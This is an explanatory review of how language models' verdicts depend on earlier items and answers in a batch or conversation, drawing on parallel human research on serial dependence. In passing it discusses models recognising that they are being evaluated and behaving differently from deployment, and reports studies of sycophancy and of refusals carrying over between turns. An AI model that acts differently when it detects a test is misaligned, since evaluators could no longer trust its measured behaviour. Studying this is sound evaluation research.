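# Sequential dependence in language model answers as a sign that an evaluation is artificial

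## Batched items, independence and the meanings of an artificial evaluation

An evaluation of a language model consists of items (questions, tasks or objects to judge) and a rule for scoring the model's answers. Evaluators often put many items, called a batch, into one prompt or conversation, mainly to save money, because every separate request repeats the same instructions. In isolated presentation, each item goes to the model in a fresh context with no other items. An item's trial history is the items and answers that come before it in the same context. If the trial history changes the model's answer, the answer shows sequential dependence. Some evaluators suspect that sequential dependence is also a sign that the model may be responding to the test and may behave differently in deployment, when real users or systems use it for their own purposes.

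*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a small example of the effect. A school exercise asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and one student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The reference answer also places the optimum within the range, and a human grader marked the student correct. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion parameters, also marked the answer correct when grading it alone, with a probability of 0.97. When Xie and Alanwar placed the same answer fourteenth in a random batch of 25, the verdict became "partial", with a probability that rounds to 1. Another random batch also produced "partial", and another produced "correct".

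The clumsy wording might make the answer borderline for a human reader, but the model's probabilities for the possible verdicts were not close. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction did not change the verdict in the first batch, so the model was not simply sensitive to any change in the prompt. The batches differed in which other answers were present, their order, and the position of the answer in question. Part of the change in verdict could therefore be a position effect, which comes from where an item appears, regardless of what precedes it.

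### How an answer depends on its context

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the contents of its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. That last part matters for batches, because the verdict on one item becomes input to the verdict on the next. Xie and Alanwar write the probability of a series of verdicts y on a series of texts x as a product over the slots t:

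p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_0, …, y_(t−1))

This formula allows the verdict y_t to depend on more than the text of its own item. When the model writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items, its context also holds the other 24 texts and the eleven verdicts it has already written. Training may teach a model to disregard most of that material, but the architecture does not enforce this. In a conversation that delivers one item per turn, the later items are not yet in the context, so only the earlier ones can affect the verdict.

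Presenting each item in a separate context removes the connection. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's standard programming interface is stateless, so the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. A request that contains only one item therefore includes nothing from the others. A beta feature lets the server keep a conversation between requests, which saves resending it but does not join separate conversations. The earlier assistant turns in a request need not come from the model, so a researcher can also insert an answer the model never gave and observe what follows.

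Memory features are the exception. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that past chats can shape responses in new ones when memory is on, so an evaluator who opens a new chat for every item but leaves memory on has not isolated the items. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an unpersonalized mode without memory or custom instructions, although limited safety-relevant context from earlier conversations may still carry over in rare, high-risk situations. This could affect a test made of dangerous requests but will hardly matter for most tests.

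### Requests that only share hardware

Engineers also use "batch" for requests that a computer processes together. Anthropic's *Message Batches* describes a service that accepts many requests at once and handles each independently, and Anthropic's *Batch processing* suggests this service for large-scale evaluations. At a lower level, servers routinely process requests from unrelated users in one pass through the same processor. The text of one request does not enter the context of another in either case. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the computation for each token position as "functionally independent" of the requests processed alongside it.

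Requests in the same hardware batch can still affect one another slightly through rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the size and shape of the batch affect the order in which the processor adds. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that 2 of 188 queries produced a different function call when only the layout of the hardware batch changed. They also ran one request repeatedly on its own and saw the raw score of a candidate token move from 24.625 to 24.5. Two candidates swapped rank, and the text diverged from that point. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs also vary with the number and type of processors, even when the model always takes its most probable token.

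Any comparison of batched with isolated answers has to allow for this noise. Xie and Alanwar measured it by running the same prompts one at a time, which changed 0.5–2.1% of decisions when models judged harm in social-media comments and graded short answers. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction changed up to 8.4%. Assigning the items to new random batches of 25 changed 11–22% of decisions for five models with four to nine billion parameters, and 6–15% for four models with 14 to 32 billion. On a third task, star ratings of reviews, where the smaller models did very well, new batches changed only 2.9–3.9%. The effect seems to depend on items leaving room for judgement. These models are all far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose sensitivity could be higher or lower.

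### What a score assumes

Most scoring treats the items as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, spells out the reasoning. Suppose that the n questions in an evaluation are random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score on question i is then

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the model's average score on that question and ε_i is the random variation of a single answer. The mean of the scores estimates the underlying skill, with a standard error of √(Var(s)/n). Dividing by n is legitimate only if each question brings fresh information. For DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, against 0.44 without it.

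Miller's groups consist of related questions, but much the same arithmetic applies if the group is a batch of answers that share a context. *GYROval* (2026) cites the survey statistician Kish's "design effect", 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. For 1,000 items in batches of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 1,000 answers then carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the true standard error is 1.8 times the naive one. The usual correction is not very reliable here, because this evaluation has 40 groups and *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) likewise argues that standard error bars fail on small evaluations, including those with grouped questions.

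Wider error bars do not settle what the score measures. When items are presented in isolation, x_i depends on the model, the item and the wording of the prompt. In a batch, it also depends on the neighbouring items, their order and the item's position. Xie and Alanwar call a grader "separable" if its verdict on an item is the same in every such context. Without separability, a score describes the model together with one way of batching the items. Repeating the evaluation with different batches does not remove this dependence. For the five smaller models, a single random batch disagreed with isolated presentation on 10.9–19.8% of decisions, and the majority verdict of fifteen random batches still disagreed on 8.4–17.8%. Isolated verdicts are not always more accurate, however. Where the two disagreed, the batch majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model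 and task.

Overall accuracy can miss changes in individual decisions. With yes-or-no decisions, two runs disagree on an item exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the share of changed decisions equals e_A + e_B − 2e_AB, where e_A and e_B are the runs' error rates and e_AB is the share of items that both get wrong. Two runs that each make 20 errors in 100 items may agree on everything or disagree on 40 items with no difference in accuracy. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports a case in which a model decided which studies a literature review should include. Batching raised the model's F2 score from 0.37 to 0.46, even though decisions improved on 29 studies and got worse on 85. F2 rewards finding relevant studies more than it penalises false alarms.

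Dependence also changes what a score predicts. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure. It assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, and notes that retained chat history can break this assumption. Suppose a model succeeds on 99% of tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of 100 successes in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Now suppose the tasks come in four independent sessions of 25, and each session has a 1% chance of failing on every task and otherwise has no failures. The average success rate is still 99%, but the chance of 100 successes in a row is 0.99^4, or about 96%.

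Dependence between answers is not an error in itself. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to predict how survey respondents would answer. They criticise the usual practice of asking one question per prompt because it treats a person's answers as unrelated. Their method groups similar questions so that later predictions can draw on earlier ones, and it raised accuracy in 46 of 48 configurations. The questions in a batch also shared example answers from the respondent, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the earlier predictions.

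### Three senses of "artificial"

People who call an evaluation artificial may mean that its score depends on how the evaluator presented the items, and would have been different with another order, batch size or set of neighbouring items. The student's answer illustrates this meaning.

They may instead mean that the model recognises the test and acts on it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated, perhaps from the test format, meaning surface features such as lettered options, rating scales and lists of unrelated questions. Acting on that knowledge is a separate step, since a model could identify a test correctly and still answer as it would have anyway.

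Calling an evaluation artificial may also mean that its sequence of items is unlike anything in deployment. Software engineers describe deployment with an operational profile, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define as a probability distribution over the inputs that a system receives in actual use. They add that for software with memory, an "input" may have to be the entire sequence since the last reset. By that standard, an evaluation could draw every question from real conversations and still be unrepresentative, because no user asks those questions in a row.

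Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The changed grade shows that packaging mattered, but it gives no reason to think that Qwen3-4B took either prompt for a test, since both were openly requests to grade schoolwork. It also doesn't show that the batch was unrealistic, because businesses batch items too. Xie and Alanwar cite Anthropic's advice to batch content moderation that need not happen in real time, and Anthropic bases its cost estimate for a platform with a billion posts a month on a batch-processing prompt.

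An evaluation can also be artificial without producing sequential dependence. Giving every item a fresh context rules out such dependence by design, but a lone question with four lettered options may still look like an exam, and the model may act on that. A prompt that runs from chemistry to French grammar to tax law would be unusual in deployment, yet a model might answer each question just as it would have answered it alone.

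Trial history can affect the current answer in three ways. With carried-over answers, the model's own earlier answer shifts a later one. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a Yes or No in the model's previous turn changed the odds of its answer to a different question. With shifted standards, the surrounding items change the standard the model applies, so a rude comment might pass as harmless after ten violent threats. With test recognition, the model recognises from the run of items that it is being evaluated and adjusts its behaviour. The student's "partial" could have come from a string of "partial" verdicts just before it or from better-written answers around it, and the changed grade alone does not show which.

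## Serial dependence in human judgement

Psychologists have known since the early twentieth century that people show sequential dependence too, from one trial of an experiment to the next. Perception researchers call it serial dependence, and much of their current work follows an experiment that Jason Fischer and David Whitney published in 2014. Participants saw a tilted, striped patch for half a second. After a short delay, they turned a line on the screen to match the tilt they remembered. Then another patch appeared at a new random angle.

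The analysis plots the participant's error on each trial (the angle of the answer minus the true angle) against the difference in angle between the previous patch and the current one. The errors leaned towards the previous patch, so when it had been tilted somewhat clockwise of the current one, people answered too far clockwise. If the previous patch had no influence, the errors would have averaged about zero at every difference. A shift towards an earlier item or answer is called attraction, and a shift away is called repulsion. The attraction was strongest when the two patches differed by about 30° and faded quickly at larger differences. It was also stronger when the patches were close together in space and time, and it occurred only when participants had paid attention to the earlier patch.

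Manassi, Murai and Whitney (2023), in *Serial dependence in visual perception*, collected 22 published studies that measured the size of the effect for orientation, and 19 of them reported attraction. At its strongest, the median pull was 2.22°. The collection included only peer-reviewed articles presented as studies of serial dependence, so it may under-represent studies that found no effect. Researchers have also reported attraction in judgements of number, facial identity, emotion, body size and works of art.

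### The previous item or the previous answer

Most of these analyses measure the pull towards the previous stimulus, meaning what the participant was shown on the previous trial. But the participant also gave an answer on that trial. If people are reasonably accurate, that answer is close to the stimulus, so a pull towards one looks like a pull towards the other.

Gallagher and Benton (2024), in *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response*, found a way to separate the effect of the previous patch from that of the previous answer. They recruited 17 people, analysed the data of 16, and gave each person 500 trials of the orientation task. Whenever a participant missed by between 10° and 30°, the computer placed the next patch halfway between the previous patch and the previous answer. For example, if the patch was at 0° and the participant answered 30°, the next patch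 would be at 15°. An answer of 20° would then lean towards the earlier answer and away from the earlier patch. The judgements were rough enough that participants missed by this much on 144 trials each on average, more than a quarter of the total.

Gallagher and Benton measured the bias by taking the median error when the previous patch or answer lay to one side of the current patch and subtracting the median error when it lay to the other side. On ordinary trials, this gave an attraction of 4.03° measured from the previous patch and 3.14° measured from the previous answer. On the halfway trials, the bias was +2.42° relative to the previous answer and −7.13° relative to the previous patch. The previous patch and answer lay on opposite sides of the current patch on these trials, so any bias towards one was also recorded as a bias away from the other. The negative figure is therefore not evidence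 that the patch itself had a repulsive effect. The experiment does show that the attraction on ordinary trials follows the previous answer.

Gallagher and Benton do not conclude that people simply repeat themselves, because an answer also reflects what the person saw. If a participant saw the 0° patch as tilted by 20° and reported this faithfully, an attraction to the earlier answer would really be an attraction to the earlier perception.

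Taubert, Van der Burg and Alais (2016) imitated a dating site in *Love at second sight*. Sixteen female students saw men's profile pictures for 300 milliseconds each and pressed a key for "attractive" or "unattractive". Each student judged 30 faces ten times, for a total of 300 trials in random order. A face received more "attractive" verdicts when it followed a face that the same student generally found attractive. The face two trials back had a weaker effect in the same direction. As a check, the researchers tested the next face, which the student had not yet seen, and it did not significantly predict the current verdict. The result held when other students decided which faces counted as attractive.

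In a second experiment, with 16 new participants, Taubert and her colleagues showed half of the pictures upside down. Inverting a face disrupts most of the processes by which people perceive it, but the keys and the question stay the same, so a habit of pressing the same key should persist when the faces switch from upright to inverted. The effect, measured as a difference in the proportion of "attractive" verdicts, was 0.09 between faces of the same orientation and 0.04 between faces of different orientations. Taubert and her colleagues interpreted this as a perceptual effect plus some response bias. That seems reasonable, although people might also be less inclined to repeat a decision when the two pictures look so different.

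Pegors and colleagues reached a different answer in 2015 by having participants alternate between rating a face's attractiveness and rating the darkness of its hair. Ratings moved towards the previous rating, even though it was for a different attribute, and away from the attractiveness of the previous face. That would mean attraction to the response and repulsion from the stimulus on the same trial. Kok, Taubert and colleagues (2017) dispute this interpretation in *Face familiarity promotes stable identity recognition*. The faces had stayed on the screen for one to four seconds, and long exposure is known to cause repulsion. Fischer and Whitney found it when they showed their patches for five seconds instead of half a second. Participants also barely noticed whose face it was when they were rating hair. Kok and colleagues showed faces for 200 milliseconds to 21 people, who answered on a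 slider that started at a random point each time. The average rating was 84.1 out of 200 after an attractive face and 80.7 after an unattractive one. Repeated key presses can't easily explain this difference because the starting point was random, but participants could still have repeated their previous judgement.

### Why the past might be useful

An answer biased towards the previous trial counts as an error in an experiment, but the same bias could be an advantage in everyday life, because most things do not change from one second to the next. Yang and Kiyonaga point out in *Serial Dependence* that people's view of the world remains continuous even though they blink, move their eyes and lose sight of objects behind other objects. Gallagher and Benton give the example of glare from a passing windscreen, which briefly hides the trees but gives no reason to think they have gone.

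A little arithmetic makes the argument more precise. Suppose that a person has a noisy impression of the current angle and an equally noisy memory of the previous one, each with a standard deviation of σ, and that the two true angles differ by d. The person answers with a weighted average, giving weight w to the memory. The average squared error is then

(1 − w)²σ² + w²σ² + w²d²

The first two terms are noise, and the third is the bias that comes from mixing in a different angle. The error is smallest when

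w = σ² / (2σ² + d²)

If the two angles are identical, the weight is one half, and the typical error falls by about 30%, as it does when averaging any two equally good measurements. If σ and d are both 10°, the best weight is one third, which biases the answer by 3.3° towards the previous angle but reduces the typical error from 10° to 8.2°. If d increases to 60°, the weight falls below 3%. The bias, w times d, therefore rises and then falls as the difference grows, as Fischer and Whitney found. *The functional role of serial dependence* (2018) derives the same pattern, with equal weight on past and present for very small differences and less weight on the past as the difference increases.

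The formula treats d as known, but a real person has only the two noisy impressions to go on, so the best policy depends on how the angles are produced. If an experimenter draws every angle at random, the last one contains no information about the next, and the best policy on average is to ignore it. People are used to stable objects and apparently do not switch to that policy in the laboratory.

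Higashi, Sugihara and Tanaka (2026), in *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness*, tested whether this habit would develop in a system with no other reason to have it. They trained neural networks on natural video with added random noise. The networks received one frame at a time, kept a memory of earlier frames and had to output a clean version of the current one. The training objective did not refer to earlier frames. They then froze the networks and showed them sequences of striped patches at random angles.

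When networks were trained with noise, the patches they reconstructed leaned towards the previous ones, by amounts ranging from 0.51° at the lowest noise level to 2.90° at the highest. Networks trained on clean video showed no significant lean (0.03°). At the middle noise level, across 100 separately trained networks, the lean was 1.81° towards the previous patch, 0.41° towards the one before it and 0.18° towards the one before that. In a public dataset of 20 people, the figures were 1.75°, 0.25° and 0.16°.

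The close match in size deserves some caution because the pull depends heavily on the training noise. In a second group of 83 people, the previous patch exerted a pull of 2.73° and the one before it 2.12°, even after Higashi and colleagues corrected for a statistical artefact that can imitate dependence on older trials. The better evidence is that the pull appeared at all and grew with the training noise. Neighbouring frames in the training videos resembled each other, so memory helped, but the test sequences were random, and the same use of memory produced errors.

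Gallagher and Benton linked serial dependence to uncertainty about the stimulus. Kok and colleagues later found that participants who had learned a set of faces well showed less dependence when rating those faces, although this appeared only after the researchers split the participants by how well they had learned. Even advocates of the functional account present it as a hypothesis. In *Continuity fields enhance visual perception through positive serial dependence*, Manassi and Whitney (2024) write that the purpose of serial dependence "remains unknown" before proposing that it makes perception more stable, accurate and efficient.

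### Seeing alike or deciding alike

The main competing explanation is that the effect arises when people make decisions. On this account, two successive patches may look as different as they are, but people still make similar decisions about them.

Fritsche, Mostert and de Lange gave this view its best-known support in 2017. After a trial of the usual adjustment task, their participants saw two patches side by side and judged whether the angles matched. The previous trial could affect only one of the two patches. Repeating the earlier decision would not help with this comparison, so any bias should come from how the patch looked. The researchers found that the affected patch seemed tilted away from the earlier one (repulsion). They attributed the attraction in ordinary adjustment tasks to decisions carried over from the previous trial. *Laws of concatenated perception: Vision goes for novelty,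 decisions for perseverance* (2019) makes the same distinction.

Other findings also point to a late stage. Gallagher and Benton describe a brain-imaging experiment in which people's answers showed attraction while activity in early visual areas showed repulsion. However, they also cite earlier imaging work that places serial dependence in those same areas. Bliss, Sun and D'Esposito (2017) report in *Serial dependence is absent at the time of perception* that the effect was missing at first and grew while people held the stimulus in memory.

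Cicchini, Mikellidou and Burr (2017), in *Serial dependencies act directly on perception*, replied with a version of the side-by-side comparison that covered a wider range of angles, and found attraction. They also had participants give the mirror image of the angle on every second trial, so that the correct answer to a patch at 45° was 315°. Serial dependence persisted, which rules out a tendency to repeat the same hand movement as the explanation. But as Gallagher and Benton note, a participant could make a biased decision about the angle and then mirror it.

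Experiments that leave out the previous answer have a similar weakness, because people may form a judgement without reporting it, particularly in a repetitive task where they expect to be asked for one. Fischer and Whitney found that attraction persisted when participants had not responded on the trial before, which seems to favour a perceptual explanation. However, experiments that made unreported judgements less likely found weaker dependence.

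Most of this evidence fits a mixture of effects, in which perception is pushed away from or pulled toward what came before, depending on exposure time and similarity, and decisions are pulled toward it. The functional account is compatible with this mixture because it concerns why the past might be useful, not the stage at which it affects judgement. A person could carry an earlier decision forward for the same reason as an earlier perception. Neither account requires participants to treat the experiment as unusual or to guess what the experimenter hopes to find.

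### Courts, loans and baseball

Serial dependence also appears outside the laboratory, when trained people make decisions that matter. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found it among American asylum judges. Courts assign these cases to their judges at random, and each judge hears them in order of arrival, so the strength of one case should not predict the strength of the next. Yet judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. The researchers estimate that the order of the cases alone reversed about 2% of decisions.

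Baseball umpires showed the same tendency. Among pitches that crossed the plate in the same place, they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, where the right call is less obvious. The third group, loan officers in India, took part in a field experiment in which their decisions did not affect any real loan. Among officers who received flat pay and approved a moderate share of applications, the order of the applications changed up to 9% of decisions. Stronger financial incentives for accuracy reduced the effect.

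All three groups alternated more than they should have, which is the opposite of attraction. Chen and his co-authors favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. People underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so after approving one applicant they expect the next to be weaker. Another possible explanation is a contrast effect, where a good case makes the next one look worse. To separate the two, the researchers compared the effect of the previous decision with that of the previous case's measured quality, much as vision researchers compare the effects of the previous answer and the previous patch. In the asylum and loan data, quality made no further difference once they had accounted for the decision. They say they may have measured quality too poorly to rule out contrast.

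Juries at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, showed the opposite pattern. *Path dependency in jury decision making* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) examines more than 27,000 verdicts by over 900 juries there between 1751 and 1808, when each jury decided many trials in a row, 42 on average. Juries convicted 69% of defendants whose case followed a conviction and 59% of those whose case followed an acquittal. Similar cases being heard together could explain part of that gap, but for the vast majority of juries, the type of offence, the defendant's sex and the possibility of a death sentence followed no detectable order. After controlling for the features of each case and for differences between juries, Bindler and Hjalmarsson estimate that a guilty verdict raised the chance of another in the next case by 6.7–14.1%. The stakes were high, since almost all convicts faced execution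 or transportation to a penal colony.

The jurors may have wanted to be consistent, especially across consecutive similar cases. A particularly upsetting case could also have affected their mood during the next one. The dependence came mainly from the most recent case and from pairs of similar cases. The asylum judges' alternation was also stronger between similar cases and between cases close in time. Similarity and recency strengthen the attraction between striped patches too, so their effects seem to generalise better than the direction of the dependence.

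Decisions can also drift over a session, which is a position effect. *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects in High-Stakes Legal Decisions* (Plonsky, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analysed 20,796 jury decisions from eighteenth-century London and 386,109 asylum decisions. Decisions became more lenient later in the sequence. The trend continued across breaks, which makes fatigue an unlikely cause, and the researchers suggest that decision-makers want to be, or to appear, consistent. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, cite a finding that performing one place later in a figure skating competition improves a skater's percentile by 2% on average. They argue that judges tend to score conservatively early in a competition because they have little to compare a performance with.

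Asylum judges and jurors were making real decisions in court, and those decisions still depended on the order of the cases. A laboratory participant whose answer changes with the previous trial is therefore not showing that they judge differently in everyday life. The laboratory presents items in random order, which makes the dependence easier to detect. When successive items are alike, leaning towards the previous answer is often correct, and an outsider cannot easily distinguish it from accurate judgement. Researchers could detect the dependence in courts because the cases also arrived in close to random order.

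The laboratory result is a less reliable guide to whether people's judgements will shift toward or away from the previous one. The students who judged profile pictures preferred a face that followed an attractive one. But Chen and colleagues, citing work by Bhargava and Fisman, report that participants at real speed-dating events were more likely to reject a candidate who came after someone very attractive.

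## How a model's earlier answers change its later ones

A Gallup poll in September 1997 asked Americans whether two politicians, Bill Clinton and Al Gore, were honest and trustworthy. Half of the respondents rated Clinton first and half rated Gore first. Clinton scored 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second. Gore scored 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, describes a simple process that would pull two ratings together in this way. With probability r, the respondent repeats the previous answer, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. If p_A and p_B are the shares of "yes" that questions A and B receive when they come first, B's share after A is

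r·p_A + (1 − r)·p_B

With r = 0.4, Gore's rating falls to 61% and Clinton's rises to 57%, close to what Gallup found. The respondents may have had other reasons for rating the two men more alike, such as wanting to seem fair. Still, r is a convenient measure of how strongly one answer affects the next.

### Streaks in conversations

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier answers affect later ones in simulated conversations with three open-weight models. They tracked hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (going along with an answer the user suggests). For each behaviour, they estimated the probability that it appeared again on the turn after it appeared, and the probability that it stayed absent on the turn after it was absent. If earlier answers make no difference, the two probabilities add up to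 1. If the model copies its previous behaviour with probability r and otherwise behaves independently of it, they add up to 1 + r.

The average sum was 1.31, as if the models had repeated themselves on 31% of turns. Refusal had the highest sums, 1.57 and 1.59 on two collections of dangerous requests, and hallucination had the lowest, 1.12 and 1.13. The commercial models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns.

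Earlier answers may not have caused these streaks, because Simhi and colleagues had sorted the questions so that each one resembled its neighbours. Suppose a model refuses half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and each question follows one of the same kind. Refusals will then follow refusals 82% of the time, and ordinary answers will follow ordinary answers at the same rate. The two rates add up to 1.64, which is higher than either average for refusal, even though the model's earlier answers have no effect on its later ones.

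Simhi and colleagues also shuffled the questions, and the streaks weakened. They conclude that carry-over occurs only in a coherent conversation. They may be right, but shuffling also separates similar questions, which would weaken the streaks even if there were no carry-over. Vision researchers had the same difficulty separating the effect of the previous patch from that of the previous answer.

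### Changing one word of the history

A researcher can solve this problem by writing the model's earlier answer for it. Marcus Armstrong did so in *Written Once, Read Differently*, using 22 open-weight models with between half a billion and about 72 billion parameters. Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other 19 had also been trained to follow instructions, which is called instruction tuning.

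One example uses the questions "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The conversation opens with a system prompt, an instruction to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey, using only the word Yes or No. The user then asks whether chess is a sport. Armstrong inserts "Yes" as the model's reply, has the user ask whether chess is mainly a hobby, and records the probabilities of Yes and No as the model's next word. Armstrong then repeats the procedure with "No" as the first reply. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so any difference in the probabilities for the second answer must come from that token.

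Armstrong expresses the second answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No:

ℓ = ln(P(Yes) / P(No))

The coupling between the two questions is the difference that the first answer makes:

κ = ℓ(after Yes) − ℓ(after No)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model calls chess mainly a hobby with a probability of 20% after saying that it is a sport, and 50% after saying that it is not. The log-odds are −1.39 and 0, so the coupling is −1.39. A negative coupling means that a Yes to the first question makes a Yes to the second less likely, while a positive coupling means that it makes one more likely. A negative coupling would be reasonable here, since people who consider chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby.

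The full experiment covered 120 entities, 30 each from activities, foods, animals and social groups. Each category had six questions. Those about social groups included whether most politicians are honest and whether they are overpaid. Armstrong asked each of the 15 possible pairs of questions in both orders, which gave 30 ordered pairs per entity and 3,600 in total.

Changing the first answer moved the probability of a second Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B. That model's couplings were all positive, so it seems to have mostly repeated its first answer. Most of the other models had both positive and negative couplings, and in some a large majority were negative. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 19% of pairs had a positive coupling.

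The changes in probability are a better guide to practical importance than the changes in log-odds. A fall from 99.99% to 99.9% lowers the log-odds by 2.3, more than the difference in the chess example, but almost never changes the answer. In about two-thirds of the pairs Armstrong used for the final measurements on instruction-tuned models, the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when asked that question alone. Kang had the same problem when testing the order of yes-or-no questions on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The answers were nearly certain for 17 of 18 pairs when the model answered directly, and for 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent. Kang warns against treating such probabilities as the spread of opinion in a population.

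In many of the conversations, the inserted answer is also one the model would almost never have given, such as a denial that chess is a game. Armstrong acknowledges that answers the model generates itself may have a different effect. And since the first answer always appeared in the model's own turn, the experiment doesn't show whether the same word from the user would have had a similar effect.

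### A shared trace of yes and no

Armstrong also looked for the effect inside the models. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Armstrong took the list at the first answer's position when the answer was Yes and subtracted the list at the same position when it was No. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, which Armstrong calls that question's commitment direction.

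The direction for "Is chess a sport?" comes from a conversation that ends with the first answer, so it contains no information about the second question. Even so, the more closely the directions of two questions agreed, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with a rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model. The correlation fell to between 0.27 and 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for similarity in the wording of the questions and in the model's state before it answered.

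The directions of different questions had much in common, so Armstrong averaged them into a single direction for each model and then removed it. If h is the model's internal state at some token, u is the shared direction (scaled to length 1) and m is the average value along that direction in ordinary text, the edit is

h ← h − ((h·u) − m)u

If ordinary text averages 1 along the shared direction, a state with a value of 5 would be lowered to 1 in that direction and stay the same in every other. Armstrong applied this edit to every token across a range of layers. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any of the 22 models. In the instruction-tuned models, removing a random direction left between 75% and 106% of the coupling, so damage to the model alone does not explain the loss.

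This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because Armstrong intervened on the suspected cause and the effect nearly disappeared. The same direction worked for chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians, which suggests that the models do not need to reason about each pair of questions separately.

The direction also has other effects. Removing it at every token greatly damaged the general language ability of a few models, especially Gemma-2-27B. Most of the damage disappeared when Armstrong left the first token of the conversation unchanged, since many models direct a large share of their attention there. With that exception, 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept the same answer to at least 90% of questions asked in isolation, but Qwen3-4B did so for only 66% and Qwen3-1.7B for only 60%. Armstrong infers that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to answer yes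 or no. The name "commitment" may therefore overstate what the direction represents, since an earlier Yes could leave a trace of agreement that affects later answers without committing the model to anything it has said.

### A system prompt that reversed the effect

The trace was similar across models, but its effect on the next answer varied. Armstrong added a step of fixed size along the shared direction, towards Yes, and measured how the second answer changed. In the three base models, the step made a second Yes less likely for 0% to 21% of questions. In the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, that share was 14% to 49%. It was 14% in Qwen3-4B but 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base model.

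Changing the system prompt also had a strong effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The share of pairs with a positive coupling was 12% when the prompt instructed the model to answer as an adult in a survey, and 81% when it described the model as a helpful assistant. The questions, the inserted answers and the model were the same in both cases.

Armstrong traced this reversal to the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Under the survey prompt, the ten most influential heads accounted for the whole effect. Under the assistant prompt, the same ten heads worked against the overall effect, with a strength equal to 70% of it. Armstrong describes this as a reversal of the sign of the circuit, the group of components that together produce a behaviour. None of the five other models tested showed this reversal. Their top ten heads under the survey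 prompt still accounted for 52% to 88% of the effect under the assistant prompt.

The survey prompt gives a model some reason to take its earlier answer into account, because it has to imitate one unspecified adult and the first answer is a clue to what that adult thinks. But people who find politicians honest probably find them trustworthy too, so a faithful imitation would be unlikely to produce negative couplings for 88% of pairs. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who tested this model as a survey respondent would predict the wrong direction of carry-over for the same model as an assistant.

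### Longer histories of judgements

Armstrong's conversations contain only one earlier answer, but a batch may contain dozens. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested what happens as earlier answers accumulate. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each domain had 21 test items: seven clearly good, seven borderline and seven clearly bad.

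Each model judged every item in isolation and after histories of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements, ten times per condition. The answers in each history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The full experiment took 84,088 requests. In 15.3% of the comparisons, the most common answer after a history differed from the most common answer in isolation. The figure was 29.3% for code and 6.4% for meals. Temkit did not compare two separate sets of isolated answers, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

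Temkit concludes that models follow the prevailing answer in their history, and that "no" pulls harder than "yes". The numbers do not support this. Temkit defines a bias score as the probability of a target answer after a history minus its probability in isolation. The target is "yes" for the mostly-"yes" histories and "no" for the other two kinds. A model that follows a mostly-"no" history should therefore have a positive score there, but the reported average is negative:

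| History | Target answer | Reported score | What it means for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | 11.3 points more often |
| Even split | "no" | −0.101 | 10.1 points more often |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | 5.3 points more often |

By the study's own definition, all three kinds of history made the models say "yes" more often. The headline score of −0.054 is the average of these three scores. Temkit takes it as a shift towards "no", but a model that became more willing to say "yes" after any history would also get a negative average, because two of the three targets are "no".

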